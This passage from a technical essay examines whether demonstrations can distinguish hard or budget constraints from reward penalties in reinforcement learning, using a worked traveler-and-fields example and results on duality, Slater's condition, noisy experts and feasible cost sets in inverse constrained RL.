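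A positive limit doesn't always lead to a tie. With the poorly marked shortcut added back, which has a reward of 2 and strays into X on one trip in a hundred, F climbs steeply from 1 to 2 as d goes from 0 to 0.01, and is flat after that. The graph has a corner at 0.01. At that limit, the constrained traveler always takes the shortcut, and so does a traveler facing any penalty strictly between 0 and 100. At a limit of 0.005, the constrained traveler takes the shortcut on half of trips and B on the other half, and only a penalty of exactly 100, which makes the two routes tie, allows this. A finite environment has only finitely many corners, so a limit chosen without regard to them will usually fall between two of them, if it restricts the agent at all.

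*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in a task with several requirements. An agent moves among three places. From the first it must go to the second or third, and from either of those it can stay or return to the first. It must spend at least a third of its time at the second place and a third at the third, and otherwise as much time as possible at the first. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability satisfies both requirements exactly. A weighted reward would instead give the agent 1 for each step at the first place, λ₁ for each step at the second and λ₂ for each step at the third. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the first place whenever it can and spends too little time at the other two combined. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes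 to that place and stays there. The required policy is optimal only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but then every policy is optimal because every place gives the same reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases should be common. An unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often requires randomization. If a randomized policy is optimal for a penalized reward, some deterministic policy must tie with it. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion about a wider class of problems that includes constrained decision processes. They conclude that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot express the goals of these problems. This is consistent with the duality proof, which shows that a constrained-optimal policy is among the optimal policies for some penalized reward but allows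 for others.

The tie also affects the guess-and-adjust routine that many algorithms use to find the multiplier. Under a hard constraint, the routine settled once the multiplier was high enough. Under a limit of 0.25, it may never settle. If λ starts at 0.95 and the step size is 0.4, the traveler takes A, which exceeds the limit by 0.75, so λ rises by 0.3 to 1.25. The traveler then takes B, which is 0.25 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 to 1.15. Two more trips using B bring λ back to 0.95, and the cycle repeats. Over four trips the traveler uses A once, as the constraint requires, but no single policy in the cycle is the right one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this kind of switching when they ran their method on the three-place task. They solve the problem by continuing to adjust the multiplier while the agent acts and including its current value in the state. The multiplier then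 records how far behind the agent is on each requirement.

How strongly a mixture of routes favors a constraint over a penalty depends on what the learner already knows about the limit. Suppose a learner sees 100 trips, 25 of them on A, and assumes that an indifferent traveler might take A with any fixed probability, all equally likely. If the learner knows in advance that the only possible constraint is a limit of a quarter, this record is about nine times as probable under the constraint as under a penalty of exactly 1. If the learner instead considers every limit between 0 and 1 equally likely, the record is equally probable under both.

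A penalty can explain a stable mixture of routes only if λ is exactly 1, because any other value predicts that the traveler always takes A or always takes B. A learner who considers a continuous range of penalties assigns zero probability to that single value. So a stable mixture in one environment is good evidence for a budget constraint, but only if the expert is exactly optimal, because an expert who makes mistakes also mixes routes.

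### Infinitely many actions

Keep the limit at zero, but let the agent choose from a continuous range. The agent picks a number a between 0 and 1, receives a reward of √a and incurs a cost of a. A limit of zero forces a = 0. An agent with a penalty of λ instead maximizes

√a − λa.

The slope of this expression is 1/(2√a) − λ, which is zero at

a = 1/(4λ²)

if λ is at least 1/2. For smaller penalties the best choice is a = 1. A penalty of 5 gives a = 0.01 and a penalty of 50 gives a = 0.0001, but no finite penalty gives a = 0.

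To enforce the constraint, a penalty must at least match the ratio of gain to cost for every violation. Here that ratio is √a/a = 1/√a, which grows without limit as a shrinks, so no finite penalty is enough. This failure requires violations whose cost shrinks faster than their gain, and having infinitely many actions doesn't guarantee that. If the reward were 3a instead of √a, the ratio would be 3 for every violation, and any penalty above 3 would enforce the constraint.

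Continuity isn't necessary either. The traveler could have infinitely many shortcuts, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where shortcut k earns 1/k more than route B and strays into X once in k² trips. The ratio of extra reward to the chance of entering X is then k. For any penalty λ, the traveler prefers every shortcut with k greater than λ to route B.

The problem in the first example disappears if the cost function penalizes every a above zero by the same amount. The best violation is a = 1, which earns a reward of 1, so any fixed penalty above 1 makes a = 0 the only optimal choice. With a limit of zero, a cost equal to a and a cost of 1 whenever a is positive define the same hard constraint. As penalties they are very different, because only the first lets the agent reduce the penalty by making the violation smaller.

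A fixed penalty for entering X would not help with the numbered shortcuts, because the traveler incurs it only on trips that stray, so the expected penalty still shrinks with the risk. To enforce the prohibition, the penalty would have to apply to choosing any shortcut with a risk of straying, whether or not the traveler strays.

A designer could also set the penalty to infinity. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sootla and colleagues did this in 2022. They added a running record of the constraint to the state and gave a reward of minus infinity once the agent had broken it, so that the agent would satisfy the constraint with probability 1. But no amount of reward can offset an infinite penalty, so it is a hard constraint written as a penalty. The question for a learner is therefore whether a finite penalty explains the behavior.

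In the √a example, an observation could in principle answer that question, because no finite penalty proportional to a would lead an expert to choose exactly a = 0. In practice, a learner measures actions with limited precision. If the measurements are accurate to 0.001, any λ above about 16 produces an action that the learner can't distinguish from zero. Even perfect measurements would not rule out the fixed charge.

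### Slater's condition

Most statements of the duality result for constrained decision processes assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below d. This rules out the √a example. Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that for convex problems the condition also guarantees that the dual problem has an optimal solution, which here means a finite multiplier.

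The reason is short. Let π̂ be a policy with cost below the limit. Since a constrained-optimal policy with return F(d) is also optimal for the penalized reward, and the multiplier is zero unless that policy uses the whole allowance, π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) + λ* [d − C(π̂)] ≤ F(d),

and therefore

λ* ≤ [F(d) − J(π̂)] / [d − C(π̂)].

The denominator is the unused allowance, φ, so if returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most 1/φ, as in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024). *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also uses Slater's condition to bound the multipliers, and remarks that many practical problems satisfy it trivially.

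The traveler with a limit of 0.25 can meet it by always taking B, which earns 1 and never enters X. The bound is therefore (1.25 − 1)/0.25 = 1, which equals the multiplier found above. In the √a example with a positive limit d, the agent can choose a = 0, so the bound is √d/d = 1/√d. The actual multiplier is the slope of F(d) = √d, which is 1/(2√d), half the bound. The bound and the multiplier are both finite for any positive d and go to infinity as d goes to zero.

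The best-known general result is in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). The duality gap is the difference between the highest return that the constraint allows and the lowest upper bound on that return that any choice of multipliers gives. The paper allows states and actions to vary continuously within closed, bounded sets, and proves that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

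This was not obvious, because the expected return is not a concave function of the action probabilities, and nonconcave problems often have duality gaps. The proof uses F, which is called the perturbation function in the paper. Given optimal policies for two different limits, some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between theirs, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. Its return and cost are also halfway between theirs, so F at the middle limit is at least the average of F at the two original limits. The same argument works for any other mixture of the two, so F is concave. By a standard theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap.

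Paternain and colleagues also consider agents whose policies come from a limited family, such as those a particular neural network can represent. The gap may then be positive, but it is small if the family can approximate every policy closely. If a policy in the family differs from the original by at most ε in every state, summed over actions, their occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so small errors can matter when the agent gives a lot of weight to the distant future.

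A hard constraint never satisfies Slater's condition, because no policy has a cost below zero. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) makes the same point about a problem whose constraint counts only how far a policy exceeds its limit.

A finite multiplier may exist without the condition, but none exists in the √a example. The highest penalized return, 1/(4λ), is an upper bound on the constrained agent's return, which is 0. Raising λ brings this bound arbitrarily close to 0, so the duality gap is zero, but no finite λ makes the bound equal 0. A zero gap, which only compares returns, therefore doesn't guarantee that a finite penalty makes the constrained agent's action optimal.

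In the traveler's original problem, by contrast, the limit can shrink to zero without affecting the multiplier. The bound from route B is [(1 + d) − 1]/d = 1 for every positive d, and a multiplier of 1 still works at d = 0. The same happens in every finite environment, because F consists of finitely many straight pieces and so cannot become vertical at zero as √d does. Linear programs are exempt from Slater's condition because, as Boyd and Vandenberghe explain, the linear constraints in any convex problem do not have to hold strictly.

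Infinite state spaces need extra conditions even with a positive limit. According to *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a countably infinite set of states needs further regularity conditions for the constrained problem and its dual to have equal values.

### Noisy experts

Real experts make mistakes, so a common model assumes that the expert chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Better trajectories are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. Under this model, a hard constraint and a penalty lead to different behavior even in a finite environment. Gaurav and colleagues explain in their review of earlier methods that treating a constraint as a negative reward makes violations less probable, while a hard constraint reduces their probability to zero.

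The mathematics resembles that of the √a example. An expert who follows the exponential model behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes expected reward plus entropy. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Moving a tiny probability p onto a route that the agent never uses adds about −p ln p of entropy. The gain per unit of violation is therefore about −ln p, which grows without limit as p goes to zero, so no finite penalty can reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

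For the traveler, the exponentials of the rewards on B and C are e and 1. If X is forbidden, the traveler takes B with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and C with probability 27%. If X carries a penalty of λ, route A is also possible, and its probability is

e^(2−λ) / (e^(2−λ) + e + 1).

With a penalty of 5 this is about 1.3%. The probabilities of B and C shrink slightly to make room for it, but their ratio to each other doesn't change. Each trip that avoids A is therefore more probable under the prohibition than under the penalty by a factor of

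1 + e^(2−λ)/(e + 1),

regardless of whether the traveler took B or C. For λ = 5 the factor is 1.0134. After n independent trips without A, the factor is 1.0134 to the power n, and it passes 20 at n = 226. The table gives the number of trips needed to favor the prohibition by 20 to 1 over several known penalties. In the last column, the traveler is less noisy and chooses each route with probability proportional to the exponential of twice its reward.

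| Penalty on X | Chance of A on each trip | Trips needed | Trips needed with less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 9% | 32 | 188 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 226 | about 10,100 |
| 10 | 0.009% | about 33,200 | about 223 million |

Once the penalty is large, each additional unit of penalty multiplies the number in the third column by roughly e, or 2.7. So a learner can rule out a mild penalty after a few dozen trips, but would need an unrealistic amount of data to rule out a severe one.

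A single trip on A would rule out the prohibition under this model, because a forbidden route has a probability of zero. If the penalty were 5, a record of 226 trips would include at least one on A about 95% of the time. But no number of trips without A can rule out every penalty, because a larger penalty always fits such a record better than a smaller one.

The table compares the prohibition with one known penalty, which makes the learner's task easier than normal. Suppose the learner knows only that the penalty is between 0 and 20 and considers all values equally likely. Each additional trip without A makes small penalties less plausible but has almost no effect on the plausibility of large ones. The evidence therefore favors the prohibition over a penalty of unknown size by only about 1.5 to 1 after 226 such trips and about 2.4 to 1 after 33,200. Reaching 20 to 1 would take around 65 million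 trips, and more if the range of possible penalties extended above 20.

These calculations assume that the learner knows the task reward. The probability of A depends only on its net value, 2 − λ, so a traveler who gives route A a reward of −3 and faces no penalty behaves exactly like one who gives it a reward of 2 and faces a penalty of 5.

They also depend on the noise model being correct, including the amount of noise. With the smaller amount of noise in the last column, 226 trips are far from enough to rule out a penalty of 5. The ratio of trips on B to trips on C helps the learner estimate the noise, since it is about 2.7 to 1 with more noise and 7.4 to 1 with less. But the same ratio can also weaken the evidence about A. In 226 trips, the noisier traveler would take C about 60 times. If the traveler took B every time, as the expert in the original example does, the learner should conclude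 that this traveler makes far fewer mistakes than assumed, so avoiding A would be expected under either explanation. As the noise goes to zero, the number of trips needed goes to infinity for any penalty above 1, and the ambiguity becomes exact again, as it is for an optimal expert.

The kind of mistake matters as much as the amount. In the exponential model, a traveler who obeys a prohibition may take the inferior route C on more than a quarter of trips but never enters X by accident. Gaurav and colleagues write, however, that when outcomes are uncertain, the probability of violating a constraint can rarely be reduced to zero. They prefer budget constraints partly because these tolerate sensor noise and occasional violations by the expert. Suppose that X is forbidden but the traveler takes A by mistake on 1.3% of trips, and otherwise chooses between B and C as before. All three probabilities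 are then the same as under a penalty of 5 with no accidents. A learner who allows for an unknown accident rate therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart, however much data there is. The sample sizes in the table are meaningful only if the learner has independent reason to believe that the expert's errors never break the rule.

Many methods of constraint inference, beginning with Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood method, use the exponential model. Under this model, forbidding a state is mathematically different from penalizing it, but the difference comes from an assumption about the demonstrator's mistakes.

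### Budget constraints with noisy experts

For an optimal expert, a budget constraint and a penalized reward did not match exactly because the right multiplier created a tie. A noisy expert that maximizes reward plus entropy has no such tie, because entropy always favors a particular mixture among routes of equal value, leaving only one optimal policy. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that under Slater's condition and any strictly convex regularization, such as entropy, the constrained problem has exactly the same solution as an unconstrained problem with a penalized reward.

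Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, the agent would choose the second action with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. A rule caps that probability at 3/4, and the agent goes up to the cap. The agent would also choose the second action with probability 3/4 if there were no cap and the rewards differed by only ln 3, or about 1.10, because the odds in its favor would be e^(ln 3) = 3 to 1. A penalty of 2 − ln 3 on the second action, or about 0.90, therefore reproduces the effect of the cap exactly. This penalty is the constraint's multiplier, and the resulting policy is the only optimal one. No number of demonstrations from this environment could show whether the agent is capped or just has a smaller reward for the second action.

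The same is true of the noisy traveler. With no restriction on X, the traveler would take A on about 67% of trips. Suppose a rule allows entry to X on at most 25% of trips, and the traveler maximizes reward plus entropy within that limit. The traveler then takes A on 25% of trips, B on about 55% and C on about 20%. A penalty of about 1.79 on X, with no limit, produces the same percentages. A mixture of routes is therefore no evidence for a budget constraint here, although it was good evidence when the expert was exactly optimal.

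Every limit above zero and below 67% has a matching penalty in this way. The penalty grows as the limit shrinks, and becomes infinite only when the limit reaches zero. The penalty of 5 in the earlier table corresponds to a limit of 1.3% of trips, so distinguishing a prohibition from that penalty is the same statistical problem as distinguishing a limit of zero from a limit of 1.3%. The number of trips required is about three divided by that limit, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

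## Can a known reward show whether an avoided state is forbidden or merely unrewarding?

The sample sizes for noisy experts assumed that the learner knows each route's reward. Such a learner would be puzzled to see an optimal traveler take route B, which has a reward of 1, when route A has a reward of 2. A learner who has only the list of trips can't tell whether the traveler gave up any reward.

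Field X might be missing from such a list for at least five reasons:

- It is forbidden. Route A pays 2, but nobody may cross the field.
- It is penalized. Route A pays 2, and crossing the field costs the traveler more than 1.
- It is less rewarding than the alternatives. The traveler finds route A muddy and gives it a reward of only 0.5.
- It is unreachable. The bridge to route A has collapsed.
- It is unsampled. The traveler does cross the field now and then, but not on any recorded trip.

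A learner can check the last two reasons with better information. If the traveler crosses X on 1% of trips, a record of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no crossing, but with 1,000 trips the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. A learner who knows the transition probabilities can work out whether any sequence of actions leads to X. The first three reasons all predict route B on every trip, so a learner who doesn't know the reward can't rule out any of them, even with more trips and known transition probabilities.

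A place can also be missing from the demonstrations because of a rule about somewhere else. If the only road to a village crosses X, a traveler who may not enter X never visits the village, even though the village itself isn't forbidden.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, describe the problem while discussing an earlier method that represents a constraint as a penalty in the reward. Once a constraint is viewed as a penalty, they write, it becomes unclear whether the expert made a motion to avoid the penalty, to do better at the task, or both. (They call the task objective a "cost function". It is a reward with the sign reversed, not a measure of violation.)

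As with the noisy expert, only the net value of route A affects the traveler's choice. Chou and colleagues conclude that this makes it difficult to learn a constraint that carries over to tasks with other objectives. For example, suppose a new task gives a reward of 5 on route A and 3 on route B. A traveler with a penalty of 3 on X values A at 2 and takes B, while a traveler who avoided A only because of the old task's rewards takes A.

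They respond by assuming that the learner knows the task objective and has to infer the constraints. They describe this approach as complementary to inverse reinforcement learning, which takes the constraints as given and infers the objective.

### What the reward adds

Suppose the learner knows that the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. This rules out a traveler who likes route B best, and one who is indifferent between the routes but can only take B. Something must explain why the traveler passed up one unit of reward on every trip.

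The trips are no evidence about whether field Y is open, however. Route C has a lower reward than route B, so the traveler would ignore it either way. A known reward makes the expert's behavior informative only about places where the expert could have earned more reward.

| Reason for avoiding the field | Enough to explain avoiding X? | Enough to explain avoiding Y? |
|---|---|---|
| The field is forbidden | yes | yes |
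| The field carries a penalty | yes, if the penalty is at least 1 | yes, at any size |
| The route pays less than B | no, it pays more | yes |

### The advantage test

In an environment with many steps, the learner needs a way to find the actions that would have paid more. Let V_r(s) be the expected task return of an agent that follows the expert's policy from state s. Let Q_r(s, a) be the expected task return of an agent that takes action a in s and follows the expert's policy afterward. The difference is the reward advantage of the action:

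Adv_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s).

For the traveler, the advantage is 1 for route A, 0 for route B and −1 for route C.

Ng and Russell's inequalities imply that no action has a positive advantage if the expert is optimal for the reward alone. So a positive advantage in a state that the expert visits proves that the task reward does not fully explain the expert's behavior.

Single actions are enough to check, because they account for any difference between whole policies. If ρ is the occupancy measure of a policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy, then

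J(π) − J(π_E) = Σ ρ(s, a) Adv_r(s, a).

This follows from writing the advantage as r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_r(s′) − V_r(s). Multiplying by ρ(s, a) and summing over all states and actions, as in the duality proof, gives the return of π minus the expert's return. A policy can therefore have a higher return than the expert only if it takes an action with a positive advantage in some state.

In a multi-step example from Yue and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid two cells wide and five cells high. It starts in the bottom left corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the top left corner. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden, and the discount factor is 0.7. From the cell just below the forbidden one, the direct route takes three steps and is worth 0.7² × 10 = 4.9. The detour through the right column takes five steps and is worth 0.7⁴ × 10, or about 2.4. The expert takes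 the detour, so going straight up has an advantage of about 2.5 over the expert's choice.

This calculation assumes that an agent in the forbidden cell would continue straight to the goal. An expert under a hard constraint never enters the cell, so we cannot observe what it would do there. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) excludes states in which every action violates the constraint, because the expert has no policy in them.

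The test also requires knowing what the expert would do in permitted states that it never visits. Suppose that route A begins with a lane, from which the traveler can either go on into X or turn back. If the learner knows that a traveler in the lane would turn back, it can calculate that entering the lane gains nothing but going on into X gains something, so the test points to X. If the learner has only recorded trips along route B, it doesn't know what the traveler would do in the lane. It can still compare the two routes as a whole and conclude that something on route A keeps the traveler away, but this could be the lane, X or the road beyond. Yue and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the learner ask for the expert's action in any state, which isn't possible with a file of recorded trips. By asking often enough, the learner can also rule out the possibility that an action is merely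 unsampled.

Smaller advantages take more data to recognize. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero advantage. If route A had a reward of 1.1 instead of 2, its advantage would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the bound would be about a hundred times larger.

### The feasible cost set

Yue and colleagues use the advantage to describe all the cost functions that could explain an expert, which they call the feasible cost set. They take the result from the earlier paper by Yue, Li and Liu. It uses a second advantage, Adv_c(s, a), with the cost in place of the reward. This is the additional discounted cost that the agent should expect from taking action a once instead of following the expert. According to the result, a cost function c is feasible if and only if it satisfies three rules in every state:

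1. If the expert sometimes takes the action, then Adv_c(s, a) = 0.
2. If the expert never takes the action and Adv_r(s, a) > 0, then Adv_c(s, a) > 0.
3. If the expert never takes the action and Adv_r(s, a) ≤ 0, then Adv_c(s, a) ≤ 0.

Both papers state it under the assumption that either the constraint is hard, or it is a budget constraint and the expert's policy is deterministic.

Under a hard constraint, the rules require the traveler's cost to be zero on routes B and C and positive on route A, because the expert incurs no cost and costs cannot be negative. The feasible cost functions therefore forbid X and allow Y. But the traveler would also take route B if both fields were forbidden, so at least one of the rules must rest on something other than the traveler's behavior.

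Rule 1 follows from the behavior and the assumption together. Under a hard constraint, the expert's expected cost is zero. Since costs are nonnegative, their average is zero only if every action the expert takes has zero cost. Under a budget constraint with a deterministic expert, the rule is trivially true because the expert takes only one action in each state, so the average cost is the cost of that action.

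Rule 1 can fail without the assumption. The traveler who may cross X on a quarter of trips takes route A with probability 0.25 and has an expected cost of 0.25. The cost advantage is 0.75 for route A and −0.25 for route B. Neither is zero, even though the traveler is optimal and takes both routes. Budget constraints usually lead to such mixtures, so the assumption excludes the usual kind of budget constraint by requiring a deterministic expert.

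Rule 2 follows from the expert's behavior and the known reward, because in any state it visits, an optimal expert would take extra reward that added no cost, whichever kind of constraint applies. For a budget constraint, Yue, Li and Liu also prove that a positive reward advantage means the expert has used its whole allowance. If some were left, the expert could take the more rewarding action with a small probability and stay within the limit. Their proof assumes that the expert reaches the state, since its policy in a state it never reaches needs no explanation.

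Rule 3, which clears field Y, has a different origin. It comes from a preference for few constraints in the definition of the feasible set, not from the demonstrations or the assumption cited in the result. In their proof, Yue, Li and Liu write that if an action would not have earned more, any cost on it leaves the expert optimal. Under a hard constraint, they then set the cost to zero because they define the feasible set as minimal, containing only the cost functions that explain the expert with as few positive cost advantages as possible.

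In the 2025 paper, Yue and colleagues instead call a cost function feasible if the expert is optimal under it, and they do not mention choosing the smallest explanation. A cost on both fields meets this definition, because route B is still the traveler's best choice. Rule 3 excludes this cost, so the restated result is too strong. Rules 1 and 2 would hold without the preference for few constraints, at least in the states the expert visits.

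Experiments that Yue, Li and Liu ran on four small grids with known constraints show the effect of rule 3. The learned policies gradually came to perform about as well as the best policy under the true constraints. But on two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones. Yue, Li and Liu explain that the missing constraints did not affect which behavior was optimal for the expert. Like a constraint on field Y, these constraints are real, but nobody could discover them by watching this expert in this environment.

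Suppose route D has a reward of 1, the same as the expert's route B, but crosses a field Z. Yue, Li and Liu explain the idea behind their result by saying that a policy with the same reward as the expert's must violate the constraint if it follows a different path. That would make Z forbidden. Under rule 3, however, an action with an advantage of zero gets no additional cost, so Z stays open. An optimal traveler may choose either of two equal routes, so trips along B support neither conclusion by themselves. If the learner assumes that the traveler tosses a coin to choose between B and D, the probability that ten trips all follow B is 1 in 1,024 when the traveler has no objection to Z. Ten such trips are therefore strong evidence of some objection to Z, but only under that assumption about ties, and even a tiny penalty on Z would explain them.

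For budget constraints, the result also fails in the opposite direction, because a cost function can satisfy all three rules without making the expert optimal. Suppose half of all trips start in the north and half in the south, and the traveler may cross X on at most half of trips. From the north, the traveler takes a path that avoids X for a reward of 0 and rejects one that crosses X for a reward of 2. From the south, the traveler takes a path that crosses X for a reward of 1 and rejects one that avoids X for a reward of 0. The rejected northern path has a higher reward and a higher cost, as in rule 2, and the rejected southern path has a lower reward and a lower cost, as in rule 3. But switching both choices would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 1, and the traveler would still cross X on only half of trips. The proof covers only one change at a time, and this improvement requires two.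 This can't happen under a hard constraint, because the expert has no violations it could give up in one place to allow more in another.

### Forbidden or penalized

Rule 2 identifies the actions that need an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is a constraint. Suppose that the expert faces no constraint and maximizes r − λc. In every state it visits, no action can then have a positive advantage under the penalized reward:

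Adv_r(s, a) − λ Adv_c(s, a) ≤ 0.

If an action's reward advantage is positive, its cost advantage must also be positive, or the inequality would fail. This is the same as rule 2, but it holds here for an expert who is penalized and not forbidden to do anything. The only added condition for this expert is that λ times the cost advantage must be at least as large as the reward advantage.

Yue, Li and Liu also give an explicit formula for the feasible costs. Under a hard constraint, the cost of an action with a positive reward advantage is

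c(s, a) = ζ Adv_r(s, a),

where ζ can be any positive number and can differ from one action to the next. The learner finds out where the cost is positive but not how large it is. For a prohibition, the size doesn't matter. A penalized reward fits whenever λζ is at least 1 for each of these actions, and the learner can always choose λ large enough, since there are finitely many of them.

In the grid example, going straight up is worth 4.9 and the detour about 2.4. Yue and colleagues show that a penalty of 3 for entering the forbidden cell reduces the value of going up to 1.9, so an agent with this penalty takes the detour. An agent that may not enter the cell also takes the detour. Both agents get the same reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and the learner knows this reward.

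If an avoided state would have yielded more reward, a known reward therefore shows that the state was not merely unrewarding. It still can't show whether the state was forbidden or penalized. If the state would not have yielded more reward, all three reasons remain possible.

### Where the nominal reward comes from

A learner rarely has direct access to what an expert wants, so the nominal reward has to come from somewhere else. Scobee and Sastry distinguish two kinds of nominal model, generic and baseline, which get the reward from different sources.

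A generic model covers a broad class of systems, such as cars in general. Its reward comes from a simplified task, such as "minimize time to the goal" or "minimize energy usage." The designer assumes, without measuring, that a particular driver wants exactly this, and the method then attributes any departure from it to constraints. It would therefore infer a constraint from a driver who takes a slower road for the view, just as it would from one who obeys a road closure.

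A baseline model describes a system at a time when researchers understood it well. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can learn the reward from behavior at that time, and constraints inferred from later behavior then represent changes since the baseline. Scobee and Sastry do this with people walking across a room. They learn a reward from walks through the empty space, then use later walks to look for an obstacle.

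For the traveler, a baseline might be a record from before anyone could have closed field X. Suppose 1,000 earlier trips include 665 on route A, 245 on B and 90 on C. Under the exponential model of a noisy expert, the difference in reward between two routes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their trips. That difference is about 1 between A and B, from ln(665/245), and about 1 between B and C, from ln(245/90). The rewards are therefore about 2, 1 and 0, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behavior. If a later record has no trips on A, 731 on B and 269 on C, the ratio of B to C has hardly changed.

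An earlier record of the traveler's trips is better evidence than a designer's guess, because the traveler once took route A and the learner could see how attractive it was. But the comparison assumes that the traveler's reward for A hasn't changed. If the path has become muddy and the traveler now dislikes it, the second record would look the same as if X had been closed. A baseline also hides any constraint that already existed when the researchers recorded it. If X was closed then too, the earlier record has no trips on A, and the learned reward for A is very low. That low reward already explains why the traveler continues to avoid A, so the learner infers no constraint.

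### When the nominal reward is wrong

Suppose X is open to everyone, and the traveler takes route B because its reward is 1 and route A's is only 0.5. A learner that assumes A has a reward of 2 calculates an advantage of 1 for A, when the true advantage is −0.5. By rule 2, it concludes that crossing X carries a penalty, and if it also assumes that constraints are hard, it reports a prohibition that doesn't exist. The table, in which the traveler takes route B in every row, shows that the opposite mistake is also possible.

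| Traveler's reward for A | X forbidden? | Learner assumes A pays | Learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 2 | X is forbidden or penalized (correct) |
| 0.5 | no | 2 | X is forbidden or penalized (false) |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | avoiding X needs no explanation (misses the rule) |
| 0.5 | no | 0.5 | avoiding X needs no explanation (correct) |

If route B closes, a planner that wrongly treats X as forbidden will take C, although the traveler would prefer A.

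The test uses only the sign of the advantage, so an error in the reward matters only if it makes an action look better than the expert's choice when it is worse, or the reverse. For example, a learner who assumes a reward of 1.5 or 2,000 for A reaches the same conclusion as one who assumes the correct value of 2. In long tasks, small errors can add up enough to change the sign. If the nominal reward is off by at most ε in each step, an advantage can be off by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 200ε, so an error of 0.01 per step could change an advantage by as much as 2.

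The demonstrations can't correct the errors in the nominal reward that most affect the learner's conclusion about X. That conclusion depends on the reward of route A, which an optimal expert who avoids X never takes. The expert's trips along route B are compatible with any reward for A, as long as the learner is free to add a constraint.

An error in the reward is also hard to tell from a penalty. In the false case above, the learner could subtract 1.5 from the assumed reward whenever the traveler crosses X, which would restore the true value of 0.5. Yue and colleagues describe the given reward as "imperfect" in their reward-correction approach. The learned correction can represent a penalty, a mistake by the designer or some of each, and the learner cannot tell how much of it comes from each. Chou and colleagues assumed a known objective to avoid this ambiguity, which returns as soon as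 the objective is uncertain.

Standard experiments don't reveal these problems. In their grid tests, for example, Yue and colleagues trained the expert on a reward and a true constraint, then gave the learner the same reward, so the nominal reward was correct by design. Such tests can show how well a method finds constraints when the reward is right, but not how often it would infer a constraint that doesn't exist when someone has to guess a person's reward.

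### Learning the reward and the constraints together

Gaurav and colleagues state that rewards and constraints are unidentifiable when a learner tries to infer both from the demonstrations.

If the reward is unknown, a learner can explain the expert's behavior with a hard constraint that forbids any set of actions the expert never takes, including the empty set. The advantage test gives a short proof. For any such set, we can define a reward of 1 for the actions in it, 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. An agent that follows the expert then earns nothing from any state, so V_r is zero everywhere and each action's advantage equals its reward. The actions in the set are the only ones with a positive advantage, so forbidding them makes the expert optimal.

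Some methods learn both an expert's reward and constraints, but they need information beyond the demonstrations. According to Yue, Li and Liu, a method by Liu and Zhu learns them from few demonstrations using a prior over rewards and constraints. Such a prior can favor one combination over another when both fit the demonstrations equally well. The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* needs someone to supply the list of objectives.

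Most recent work that compares or improves methods still assumes the reward is known. Yue and colleagues include the reward in their definition of the inference problem, and even their reward-correction approach needs it. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) do not require the learner to know the transition probabilities or the form of the constraint, but they do require the reward. They describe this as standard in inverse optimal control, which infers objectives or constraints from optimal behavior. The main method they compare theirs with uses datasets that record the reward of every transition. In their conclusion, they list the assumption of a known, differentiable reward as a limitation. They also cite four papers from 2020 to 2024 as examples of how constraint inference can adapt to unknown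 transitions or rewards.

An appendix to the same paper describes a variant with an "unknown reward," in which a neural network replaces the reward formula. But the researchers train the network on the true reward values, so the learner doesn't have to infer from behavior what the expert wants. In the traveler's case, this would be like hiding the list of rewards but telling the learner the correct reward for each example trip. The variant tests whether the method can work with an approximation of the right reward, but not whether it can work without knowing the reward.

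The better of two versions requires even more information, because it also trains the network to match the gradient of the true reward, which is the rate at which the reward changes as the state or action changes. Since these tasks have continuous states and actions, the learner can use the gradient to check whether a small change would have earned more reward. For example, a driver's reward might rise with speed, yet the driver never exceeds 100 km/h. The reward is still rising at that speed, so something else must be holding the driver back. If the learner's reward were flat there, the learner would have no reason to infer a constraint.

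A network can match the reward's values closely and still get its slope wrong. Suppose the true reward is x and the network has learned x + 0.01 sin(200x). The two never differ by more than 0.01, but the true slope is always 1, while the learned slope varies between −1 and 3. The learned reward therefore falls in some places, even though the true reward rises everywhere.

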